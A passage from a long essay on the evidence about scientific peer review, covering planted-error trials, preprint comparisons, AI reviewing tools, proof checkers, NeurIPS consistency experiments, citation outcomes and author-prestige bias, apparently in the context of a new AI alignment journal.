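The 2021 proposer had hoped to avoid this choice by accepting longer versions of conference papers. The Alignment Journal accepts them only if they add something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Proofs omitted from the conference version are not enough. For someone with a theorem that NeurIPS might accept, it is still safest to submit there first and write a deeper paper afterwards. Researchers risk least by choosing the journal if no conference would accept their work or if they have secure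 jobs. If the journal attracts mainly the first group, it could become the last resort that critics described in 2021.

The founders have named some of the same dangers, including that the journal could become a bottleneck for people chasing status or waste researchers' time. They have promised to publish its turnaround times, reviewer workload and author satisfaction, and to continue only if the community responds well and the editors still think the journal does more good than harm. Those figures will show whether the journal is fast and well liked, but somebody would have to plant errors or recheck papers to learn whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

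## Whether reviewers find errors and improve papers

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, has planted errors in papers to learn how many its reviewers would notice. For a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned reports. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

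The trial also tested anonymity by hiding authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither measure changed how many weaknesses reviewers found. This gives little support to Thorstad's view that reviewers criticise more freely when authors cannot identify them. But he was thinking of reviewers who depend on an author's goodwill or money, and most of the *BMJ*'s reviewers probably had no such tie.

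In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial at the same journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 percent. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis, reports averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for the other two papers.

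These figures could be too low. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, or made less effort because nothing depended on the result. The figures could also be too high, because reviewers knew someone was checking their work. A few searched for the paper, realised somebody had tampered with a published article, and looked harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

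Journals normally ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer finds 29 percent of the major errors, and all errors are equally easy to find, two independent reviewers together find about half of them and three find nearly two thirds. But reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors. Suppose a paper has nine major errors, and 60 percent of reviewers would notice each of the three easy ones but only 13 percent would notice each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds about 2.6 errors, or 29 percent, but three reviewers together find only slightly more than half of the nine.

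### What reviewers missed

The *BMJ* reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial sorts people into groups. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the rest. The reviewers were worse at finding errors in the study's context. One possible reason is that anyone trained in clinical trials knows to check the randomisation, while a reviewer has to know the subject to judge the context. The papers dealt with medical records and communication, which were outside many reviewers' specialities.

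Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. Schroter and colleagues thought that all three papers deserved rejection, and 76 percent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only about two of its nine major errors. One serious error is enough reason to reject a paper, so reviewers can sort papers tolerably well while missing most of their errors. They are much less useful for correcting errors, because an author who fixes only the two errors they named will submit a paper with seven major errors to the next journal.

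A paper's result can also affect how hard reviewers look for errors. In one experiment, reviewers each read one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, with identical methods but different results. Those who read the version reporting no effect found more errors and rated the methods lower than those who read the version with a positive result.

Ordinary readers do not necessarily do better. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes a study in which 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95 percent of its 39 discrepancies. These were pairs of statements that could not both be true, so finding them took patience more than expertise. Postpublication review needs only one reader to notice each problem and tell the others, but a paper can have a large audience without anyone willing to compare its numbers line by line.

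### Whether training helps

Between the first and second papers, Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a day-long workshop, sent others a self-study package, and gave the rest no training. The second paper went out two or three months later, and the third about six months after that.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
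| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. In the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each group's initial performance. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve, which is a reason for caution about surveys of academics on how well review works.

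Other trials have found little or no benefit from training or reminding reviewers. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the *BMJ*'s, and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although results varied considerably between trials. Schroter and colleagues note that longer training in statistics and epidemiology is associated with better reviewing, but people who choose such training may differ from other reviewers in other ways.

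### From preprint to journal article

Even if reviewers miss most errors, the ones they catch could make papers noticeably better. Researchers can look for such improvements by comparing preprints with the versions that journals later published.

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and journal versions of 184 papers in biology and medicine from the first months of COVID-19. Four people read both versions of each abstract and judged how far the meaning had changed. They had to do this by hand because software that counts changed words was a poor guide. Some authors rewrote nearly the whole abstract without altering its claims, and others changed a main conclusion with a few words.

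| | COVID-19 papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change to the abstract | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Major change to a main conclusion | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| More of the data made available | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Less of the data made available | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Median time from preprint to journal | 19 days | 101 days |

Most of the remaining abstracts strengthened, softened or slightly altered a conclusion. Only one of the 184 articles contradicted its preprint. Figures and tables were unchanged or only rearranged in more than three quarters of the papers, and gained or lost significant content in about 23 percent.

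Studies that looked beyond the abstract found more changes. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 119 trials and found substantial differences in 65. The results for the main outcome differed in 33, but the conclusion changed in only two. *An evaluation of the preprints*, on the 2022 mpox outbreak, found that some part of the methods had changed in 44 of 60 papers. The statistical analyses had changed in 15 of the 36 papers that included them.

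Changes between the preprint and the journal article are not always improvements. In eight of the 119 COVID-19 trials, the two versions had different primary outcomes, the measure researchers use to judge the treatment. Researchers should choose this measure before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one came out well. A later change may correct a mistake in the preprint or hide a disappointing result. Six of the eight trials were positive, which fits either explanation.

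Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, measured improvement more directly. They listed facts that a biomedical paper should report, such as the statistical test used and the source of the animals, and three people checked each paper against the list. In 56 pairs of a preprint and its journal version, the journal version reported 4.7 percentage points more of the items that applied to it, or roughly one more item out of about 26. The largest change was in statements about conflicts of interest, which appeared in 46 percent of the preprints and 84 percent of the articles. Journals usually require these statements at submission, before any reviewer sees the paper. Without that item, the gain fell to 3.3 points.

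### Why review may not deserve the credit

Differences between a preprint and its journal version can have causes other than peer review. Colleagues or online readers may have sent comments. The authors may have found a mistake themselves, or collected more data as an epidemic went on. Copy-editing and submission forms lead to further changes. Brierley and colleagues state that their study does not measure the effect of peer review.

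The comparison can also make review look less useful than it is. In a survey that Brierley and colleagues cite, 86 percent of authors said they posted their preprint before getting reviews from their first-choice journal. The rest posted later, so some preprints already contained improvements reviewers had asked for. Authors who expect a strict referee may also correct a paper before anyone else sees it. And when reviewers keep a bad paper from being published, there is no journal version to compare. The COVID-19 sample was unusual in including only preprints that reached a journal within months.

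Carneiro and colleagues found weak evidence that journals' selection of papers matters more than revision. Papers that journals later published had scored 68.8 percent for reporting as preprints, compared with 61.1 percent for those still unpublished at the end of 2018. This gap is larger than the improvement from preprint to published article. However, the comparison includes only 19 unpublished preprints, and some of their authors may never have submitted them to a journal.

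A journal could isolate the effect of review by randomly assigning submissions to different kinds of review. Aczel and colleagues consider this the most rigorous design but also the most demanding, because authors and journals have to agree to it and may behave differently when they know about the experiment. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* reports that few randomised trials of peer review exist, and that a Cochrane review found little evidence that it ensures the quality of biomedical research. The benefit that most academics take for granted has little experimental support, although a shortage of trials does not show that review fails.

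Reviewers' letters show what reviewers asked for. In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse the review correspondence for papers in *Nature Communications*. Criticism was heaviest in the first round and was mostly about the papers' core claims, with less about presentation. By contrast, when Ware asked academics how review had improved their last paper, they most often mentioned presentation. Both findings could be true if reviewers criticise the claims and authors respond largely by rewording them.

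The letters also show reviewers making mistakes. Reviewers of randomised trials in the BioMed Central medical journals asked for relatively few changes to the reporting of methods and results, and missed important gaps. Most of their requests were helpful, such as asking authors to tone down conclusions that went beyond the results. But they sometimes asked for analyses the researchers had not planned, and each one increases the chance of mistaking a coincidence for a finding.

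### Fraud

Reviewers are even worse at finding invented data. A competent fraudster removes the contradictions that a careless author would leave in a paper, so reviewers who don't see the raw data have little evidence of the fraud. *Publication's Gold Standard* gives the example of the stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-Suk, who published two fraudulent papers in *Science*.

Nobody knows how many fraudulent papers reviewers have turned away, because journals keep rejected manuscripts private and rarely investigate them. Still, reviewers cannot check data that authors do not share, and Brierley and colleagues found limited access to data for 38 percent of the papers they sampled.

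Reviewers often ignore material they could check. Researchers sometimes register their plan of analysis before they collect data, so that others can see whether they kept to it. In an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 5 percent of individual reviewers mentioned looking at the plan. Some may have looked without saying so, but reviewers like these would be unlikely to catch a dishonest author.

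Software is better suited than reviewers to the tedious work of checking for copied text, reused images and citations to papers that do not exist. Catching a fraudster who has avoided these mistakes usually requires seeing the original records or repeating the work.

### AI feedback to reviewers

As AI helps authors produce more papers, conferences have begun to use it in reviewing too. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which tried to improve human reviews instead of replacing them. It took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

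Their system read each selected review alongside the paper and commented on it privately about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out where the paper already answered their questions, and flagged rude remarks. Five linked language models drafted, merged and checked the comments for about 50 cents per review. Reviewers could ignore the advice, and neither the authors nor the area chairs saw it.

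The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other afterwards.

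These results show that AI can get reviewers to explain themselves, but not that they found more mistakes. The system was not designed to add new criticisms. If a reviewer had overlooked a faulty proof, the feedback would have made the review clearer without identifying the error. But authors can act on a precise objection more easily, so the system may have helped them correct errors that reviewers had already found.

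### AI tools that look for mistakes

Other tools read the paper itself. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

| Who looked | Where the errors were | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in Godlee's trial | One medical paper with eight errors | 25% |
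| Reviewers in Schroter's trial | Three medical papers with nine major errors each | 29% to 33% |
| Weakest AI system in Litvak's test | Ten psychology papers with 100 errors in all | 30% |
| Best AI system in Litvak's test | The same ten papers | 71% |
| All of Litvak's AI systems together | The same ten papers | 93% |

The human and AI figures in the table can't be compared directly because they come from different papers with different errors. They still suggest that a good AI system now finds a useful share of the errors that a human reviewer would probably miss.

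The combined figure is high because the systems made partly different mistakes, which is the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. An editor can therefore gain a good deal by running several tools. But all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reader won't notice that a paper omits the number of participants who dropped out without thinking to look for it.

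Litvak did not count false alarms, so a useless tool that marked every sentence as wrong would have caught nearly every inserted error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did measure false alarms. Its checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported. They agreed with 83.2 percent, so about one report in six was a false alarm.

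That is good enough for an editor who investigates each report, but a poor basis for rejecting papers automatically. If a conference received five such reports on each of 20,000 submissions, about 17,000 of the 100,000 reports would be wrong, and somebody would have to spend time answering them. The figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. An editor needs both numbers for the same tool, because a tool that reports only high-confidence findings will raise few false alarms but miss more mistakes.

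*FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether AI can find and locate errors in papers, describes earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper. It did better when asked specifically to look for errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same may be true of people. A referee who has to summarise a paper, judge its novelty and recommend a decision may have little time left to check the equations.

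### Proof checkers

A program can verify a mathematical proof, not just report likely mistakes in it. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier results or accepted axioms, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, or on whether a person or an AI system found it.

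To get this certainty, someone has to translate the work into Lean. The translator may make a mistake in the statement of the theorem, in which case Lean will correctly verify a proof of something else. For example, Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. This is convenient and causes no contradiction, but a formal theorem can then cover cases that the author never meant to include. A reviewer therefore still has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and check that the author has not left a gap or added a convenient axiom.

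Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is useful. Suppose a researcher proves that any AI system meeting three conditions will let people switch it off. If no system could meet all three conditions at once, the theorem is true but empty, and Lean will still accept it. If some systems could meet them but nobody would ever build one, the theorem is still of little use. A reviewer has to know about AI systems as well as proofs to notice this.

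### Integrity and scientific value

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to extending automatic checks from correctness to quality and distinguishes two uses of AI in review. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it claims to be, for instance that its citations exist and that its code and data produce the numbers it reports. These checks can find problems in a paper, but a paper that passes may still be worthless. Epistemic filtering uses signs that a machine can detect to judge how much a paper adds to knowledge.

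Hullman thinks current AI systems are well suited to basic integrity checks, but that toolmakers go wrong when they treat other signs as proof of quality, such as whether a result holds up when someone repeats the study. If a model scores well on a test because the answers were in its training data, anyone who repeats the test will get the same high score, but the claim about the model's ability will still be false. Conversely, a method may be a real improvement even if the test is too small to show it reliably.

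Another popular check is to repeat an analysis with many different choices, such as which variables to include, and count how often the result holds. Researchers choose which versions to run, and a different selection would give a different percentage without any new evidence. A busy reviewer may nevertheless take a result that holds in 70 of 100 versions to be 70 percent likely to be true. Requiring authors to register their plans in advance helps readers tell a prediction from an explanation invented later, but it puts exploratory work at a disadvantage, and much of machine learning advances by exploration.

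Authors will also adapt to whatever a tool rewards. If it favours results that survive many variations, they will run more variations and may spend less time checking whether they are measuring the right thing. Hullman argues that leaving the decision to a human reviewer does not solve this, because people rely too heavily on automatic warnings when they lack the time or knowledge to check them.

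Human reviewers also use rough signs of quality and rarely say which ones, so Hullman's argument is not a reason to leave them to work without AI. Rather than a ban on AI reviewing, Hullman wants toolmakers to state what each sign is evidence of, which decision it should inform and when it will mislead. A worked example using psychology studies shows why these details matter. Knowing whether a result had replicated helped to judge how strong the effect was compared with the noise, but not whether its reported direction was right.

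### Proofs, experiments and arguments in AI safety

A theorem about AI systems is the easiest of these to check. If its authors supply a Lean version of the proof, a computer can check each step, and reviewers can spend their time on the definitions, the assumptions and whether the result applies to any system people might build. An editor could reasonably ask for a Lean version when a proof is long or an important claim depends on it. Without one, AI tools can look for gaps, but a person still has to decide whether each reported gap is real.

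Checking experiments takes more human judgement. Software with access to the code and data can rerun the analysis and look for test questions that leaked into the training set, as a reviewer did in the earlier example of a tool for predicting false answers. But it may miss that the authors left out the ten prompts on which their method failed. Editors could catch some omissions by asking every author the same questions, including how many versions of the experiment they ran. People who know the subject still have to judge whether an experiment measures deception or only something that resembles it. When a company keeps its model and data private, outside reviewers cannot do even the basic integrity checks, so a journal's approval means less.

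Conceptual arguments are the hardest to assess, and the planted-error experiments offer little guidance because they used reports of medical and psychological research. Researchers could run a similar trial on essays about AI risk. They could delete a premise from an argument, or use "goal" to mean a system's training objective on one page and its own aim on the next, and count how many human and AI reviewers noticed. This would measure how well reviewers detect bad reasoning, but not how well they detect false premises about future AI, because the researchers would not know which premises were false.

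## Whether review picks out the better work

Reviewers can tell that one paper is worse than another without finding every mistake in either, and journals only need a ranking to sort papers. Researchers have tested these rankings by giving the same papers to separate groups of reviewers, and by tracking which accepted and rejected papers other people used over the following years.

### Why reviewers disagree

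Inter-reviewer reliability is how far independent reviewers of one paper agree, beyond what chance would produce. Chance matters because reviewers at a selective venue often agree by accident. If two reviewers each reject 75 percent of papers at random, they will give the same verdict on 62.5 percent of them, mostly rejections. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

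Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

Agreement between reviewers is usually low. Lorig cites a study from 2000 in which reviewers in clinical neuroscience agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 computer science conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

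Some of this disagreement is noise. A reviewer may be tired, misread a proof or skip the appendix, and might reach a different verdict a week later. But reviewers can also disagree because they value different things. Suppose one paper deserves 9 out of 10 for rigour and 4 for importance, and another deserves the reverse. A reviewer who cares mainly about rigour will prefer the first, and one who cares mainly about importance will prefer the second, even though both have judged the papers accurately.

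Adding reviewers averages out noise, as the jury theorem implies. It doesn't settle differences in values, because the verdict then depends on which values are most common among the reviewers. An editor could instead ask reviewers to score each quality of a paper separately, then decide how much each score should count.

Reviewers can disagree in both ways about most of what they judge. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that a reviewer can see from the manuscript whether its reporting is complete, but that there is no reliable ground truth for its novelty or significance when the decision is made. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* reports that even co-authors disagree about how good their paper is. In a test described in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, several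 editors of one journal screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, because they applied subjective criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

### Two committees, the same papers

As chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two independent committees. They report the results for 166 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

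NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues reported almost the same result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The computer scientist Hannah Bast ran a smaller version at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), described in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM). Two twelve-member committees each judged all 51 submissions to one track.

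| | NeurIPS 2014 | ESA 2018 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 51 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (26%) | about 10 (20%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers the other committee refused | 49% | 42% | 51% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 74% | 76% | 77% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much. In 2014 they agreed on 74 percent of the papers, while random choices at the same acceptance rates would have agreed on 61 percent. Kappa was about 0.33 in 2014 and about 0.34 in 2021. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, so growth does not seem to have made its decisions much less consistent.

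At ESA, the two committees agreed most about the bad papers. One committee gave 20 papers a clear rejection and the other gave 17, and neither considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected. They agreed much less about the best papers. Nine papers received only top scores from one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them. If each committee had accepted only its favourite 10 percent, their lists would have overlapped by 40 percent.

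NeurIPS committees also had difficulty agreeing on the best papers. In 2021 each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the shared papers for a spotlight or an oral presentation, the conference's main honours. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that the committees agreed on only three. Making a conference more selective would therefore probably make its decisions more arbitrary.

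Discussion among reviewers at first increased agreement between the two ESA committees. Bast compared how the committees ranked the papers they had considered accepting, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The figure rose from 0.46 before discussion to 0.63 after reviewers had discussed individual papers, then fell to 0.58 after the committees had compared and voted on the borderline cases. Bast thinks these results are probably better than a typical conference would get, because ESA is a close-knit community and the organisers kept reminding reviewers to reply.

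Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores to estimate where the inconsistency came from. Their model treats a score as the sum of three parts: a quality on which all reviewers agree, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After removing harshness, they found that shared quality and personal opinion each explained about half of the remaining variation. Their estimate for shared quality may be too high. Arbuzov and colleagues ran a simulation and had to attribute about 70 percent of the variation in a single review to the individual reviewer to match the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. Neither estimate separates noise from differences in values, because personal opinion includes both.

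Agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly, and they see some value in inconsistency, which helps unconventional authors in Muller's model. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models could be much more consistent than human ones. But models with the same blind spot would all reject the same good papers.

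### Resubmitting published articles

In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that they had been sent a published article. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review, mostly citing serious methodological flaws, as Lorig recounts.

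Peters and Ceci's study can't show that reviewers favour famous institutions, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. It had no control group, which would have required resubmitting similar articles with the prestigious names still attached and comparing the results.

The journals also rejected about 80 percent of all submissions. If they had chosen papers by an unbiased lottery at that rejection rate, the articles' earlier acceptance would have given them no advantage, and the journals would have had a 44 percent chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine.

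On the other hand, the journals did worse than the NeurIPS committees, each of which accepted about half of the papers the other had accepted. If each article had a 50 percent chance of acceptance, eight or more would be rejected only 2 percent of the time. The psychology journals may have been less consistent, or removing the original authors' names may have mattered. The articles were also about two years old, so reviewers who did not recognise them might still have felt that they added nothing new. That doesn't easily explain the complaints about methods, though reviewers who find a paper dull may look harder for faults in it.

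### Verdicts and later citations

Citations give a rough measure of whether other researchers found a paper useful. But a paper describing a common laboratory technique can collect more citations than an important discovery, and Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't measure use in industry, policy or teaching. Acceptance can also raise a paper's citations by bringing it more readers, so a study that uses citations to test reviewers' judgment has to account for that effect.

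*What Do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2020) matched submissions to four leading economics journals with their later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. Publication in a leading journal explains only part of the link between recommendations and citations. Economists often post drafts, so Card and DellaVigna could also follow rejected papers. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reports that, among the rejected papers, those with better reports still received more citations. Some of those may have gone on to better journals than the others, but the referees had evidently noticed something that later readers also valued.

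Editors gave more weight to referees who had published a lot, although those referees' recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did. An editor choosing reviewers for a new field doesn't need to insist on people with long publication records.

At NeurIPS, reviewers' scores were less informative. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between score and citations seven years later among the 414 papers accepted in 2014. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22, so the scores explained about 5 percent of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Part of the contrast may be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a relationship is hard to detect when one measure hardly varies.

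Separate scores might help reviewers pick out better work. NeurIPS also asked reviewers whether a paper was likely to have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers had a small but significant correlation with citations (0.16). Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are then more likely to cite.

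*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. The journals accepted 62, desk-rejected 722 and rejected the rest after review (Physics Today, *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*). The accepted papers later had more citations on average than the rejected papers that other journals published. The elite journals' prestige could explain that difference, but not why papers rejected after review also had more citations than desk-rejected papers, since the elite journals had published neither group. The editors' first impressions therefore predicted later citations to some extent.

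The journals rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without consulting reviewers. But the 62 papers they accepted were less than 8 percent of those eventually published anywhere, so if they had chosen at random, they would still have rejected all 14 about a third of the time. The result gives no evidence that the journals could recognise an exceptional paper, but 14 papers are too few to show that they were biased against such papers.

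*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* deals with the effect of prestige more directly by comparing rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that eventually published them, so both groups benefited from the same journal's name. On average, the rejected manuscripts received 40 percent as many citations as that journal's median paper. The first journal's editors and reviewers had apparently identified weaknesses that were still there when the second journal published the manuscripts.

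### Scores for grant proposals

Grant reviewers have a harder task because they judge research that nobody has done yet. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents. The link held among applicants with similar records, according to slides published by COSSA (2015), a consortium of American social science associations. The panels therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

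Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent. Within this group, a randomly chosen more productive project would have had a better score than a randomly chosen less productive one only about 54 percent of the time. The scores helped to identify the top 2 percent but carried almost no information about the rest.

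Both findings can be true. With 130,000 grants, even a weak tendency produces a clear difference between averages, though it hardly helps in choosing between two particular proposals. Funding agencies often have to make that choice, because they typically set the cutoff somewhere between the top 10 and 20 percent.

All these projects received money, so funding itself cannot explain the difference, whereas publication might explain such a difference between papers. But better-scored projects tended to receive larger budgets, and their teams may have published more for that reason. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that funded grants are a poor test of review because they make the scores look less useful than they were. Funded grants cover a narrow range of scores, and officials do not choose the few lower-scored ones at random.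 Before receiving the money, applicants may also have fixed the problems that reviewers found.

### Famous authors

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues measured how an author's name affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Some saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the associate's, and some saw neither.

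| Author shown to reviewers | Share who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Little-known associate | 65% |

The paper was the same in every case, so the name made a large difference. But a single paper by an extremely famous author can't show how large the effect usually is, because most authors are much less well known.

Google Research's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* describes a conference experiment that found the same tendency among ordinary submissions. At the 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining, the organisers gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable to papers from famous authors and prestigious institutions, and chose to review those papers more often.

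Observational studies are harder to interpret. An analysis of 110,303 evaluations at *Science* and *Science Advances*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that authors at prestigious institutions were more successful. Those authors may also have submitted better papers. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 28 economics journals, in which those that showed reviewers the authors' names published more papers that later had little impact. The two groups of journals may also have differed in other ways.

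Reviewers might be justified in relying on reputation if prominent authors write better papers. Card and DellaVigna's results offer some evidence that they do, since papers by highly published economists received more citations than other papers with equally good referee reports. Referees may have held these economists to a higher standard, or readers may have cited the papers because the economists were famous. But even if reputation is a good guide, a reviewer who relies on it adds little, because readers can see the author's name for themselves.

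These findings raise concerns about the Alignment Journal's decision to show reviewers the authors' names. They also partly support Heesen and Bright's suspicion that prepublication review favours famous authors, but they don't show whether readers of an open archive would favour them even more. Hiding names doesn't eliminate noise, either. NeurIPS used double-anonymous review in 2014, and each of its two committees still rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

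### Novel work

Critics of peer review often say that reviewers reject new ideas, and an experiment with grant proposals supports them. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, with novelty measured by how many of a proposal's topic combinations were new to the literature. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

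Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found the opposite at journals. *Is novel research worth doing?* covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The team measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combination of cited journals was. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth, and editors favoured novelty even when the reviewers' recommendations were the same. But manuscripts whose references mostly followed familiar patterns were also 16.3 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those that departed from them most. The journals seem to have favoured new ideas most when the rest of the paper was familiar.

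The two studies may not conflict. A finished paper has results that show reviewers whether an unusual idea worked, while a proposal has only the idea. The journal study also includes only submitted papers, and authors with the strangest ideas may have expected rejection and submitted elsewhere. Neither measure would detect a radical claim in a paper with ordinary topics and references.

An older comparison suggests that review may keep some of the most influential papers out of a journal. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* let academy members publish their own work by an easier route than the standard review that other authors faced. The Scientist's *PNAS review policy by numbers* reports that, in a sample of more than 2,600 papers, the members' papers had fewer citations on average, but the most cited tenth of them had more citations than the most cited tenth of the others.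 Lighter review may have let through more weak papers and more exceptional ones. But academy members are prominent scientists, so their best papers may have been cited more because of who wrote them.

### Weak, middling and outstanding papers

Arbuzov and colleagues used the NeurIPS experiments to estimate how a paper's chance of acceptance depends on its quality when three reviewers read it and the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions.

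| Paper's true rank among submissions | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% |
| Top 3–10% | 74% |
| Top 10–25% | 51% |
| Top 25–50% | roughly 25% |
| Bottom half | 5% |

The figure for the fourth row follows from the other rows and the overall acceptance rate. The figures come from a simulation that defines quality as whatever all reviewers' judgements have in common. If every reviewer overrates long proofs, long proofs count as quality in the model.

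Reviewers are most reliable about clearly weak papers. In the simulation, a paper from the bottom half has a one in twenty chance of acceptance, and at ESA neither committee considered a paper that the other had clearly rejected. Manuscripts that medical editors rejected without review were also cited less later than those they sent to reviewers. A rejection alone is much weaker evidence that a paper is poor, because a selective venue also rejects many good papers. In the simulation, about one in eight rejected papers belongs in the top quarter.

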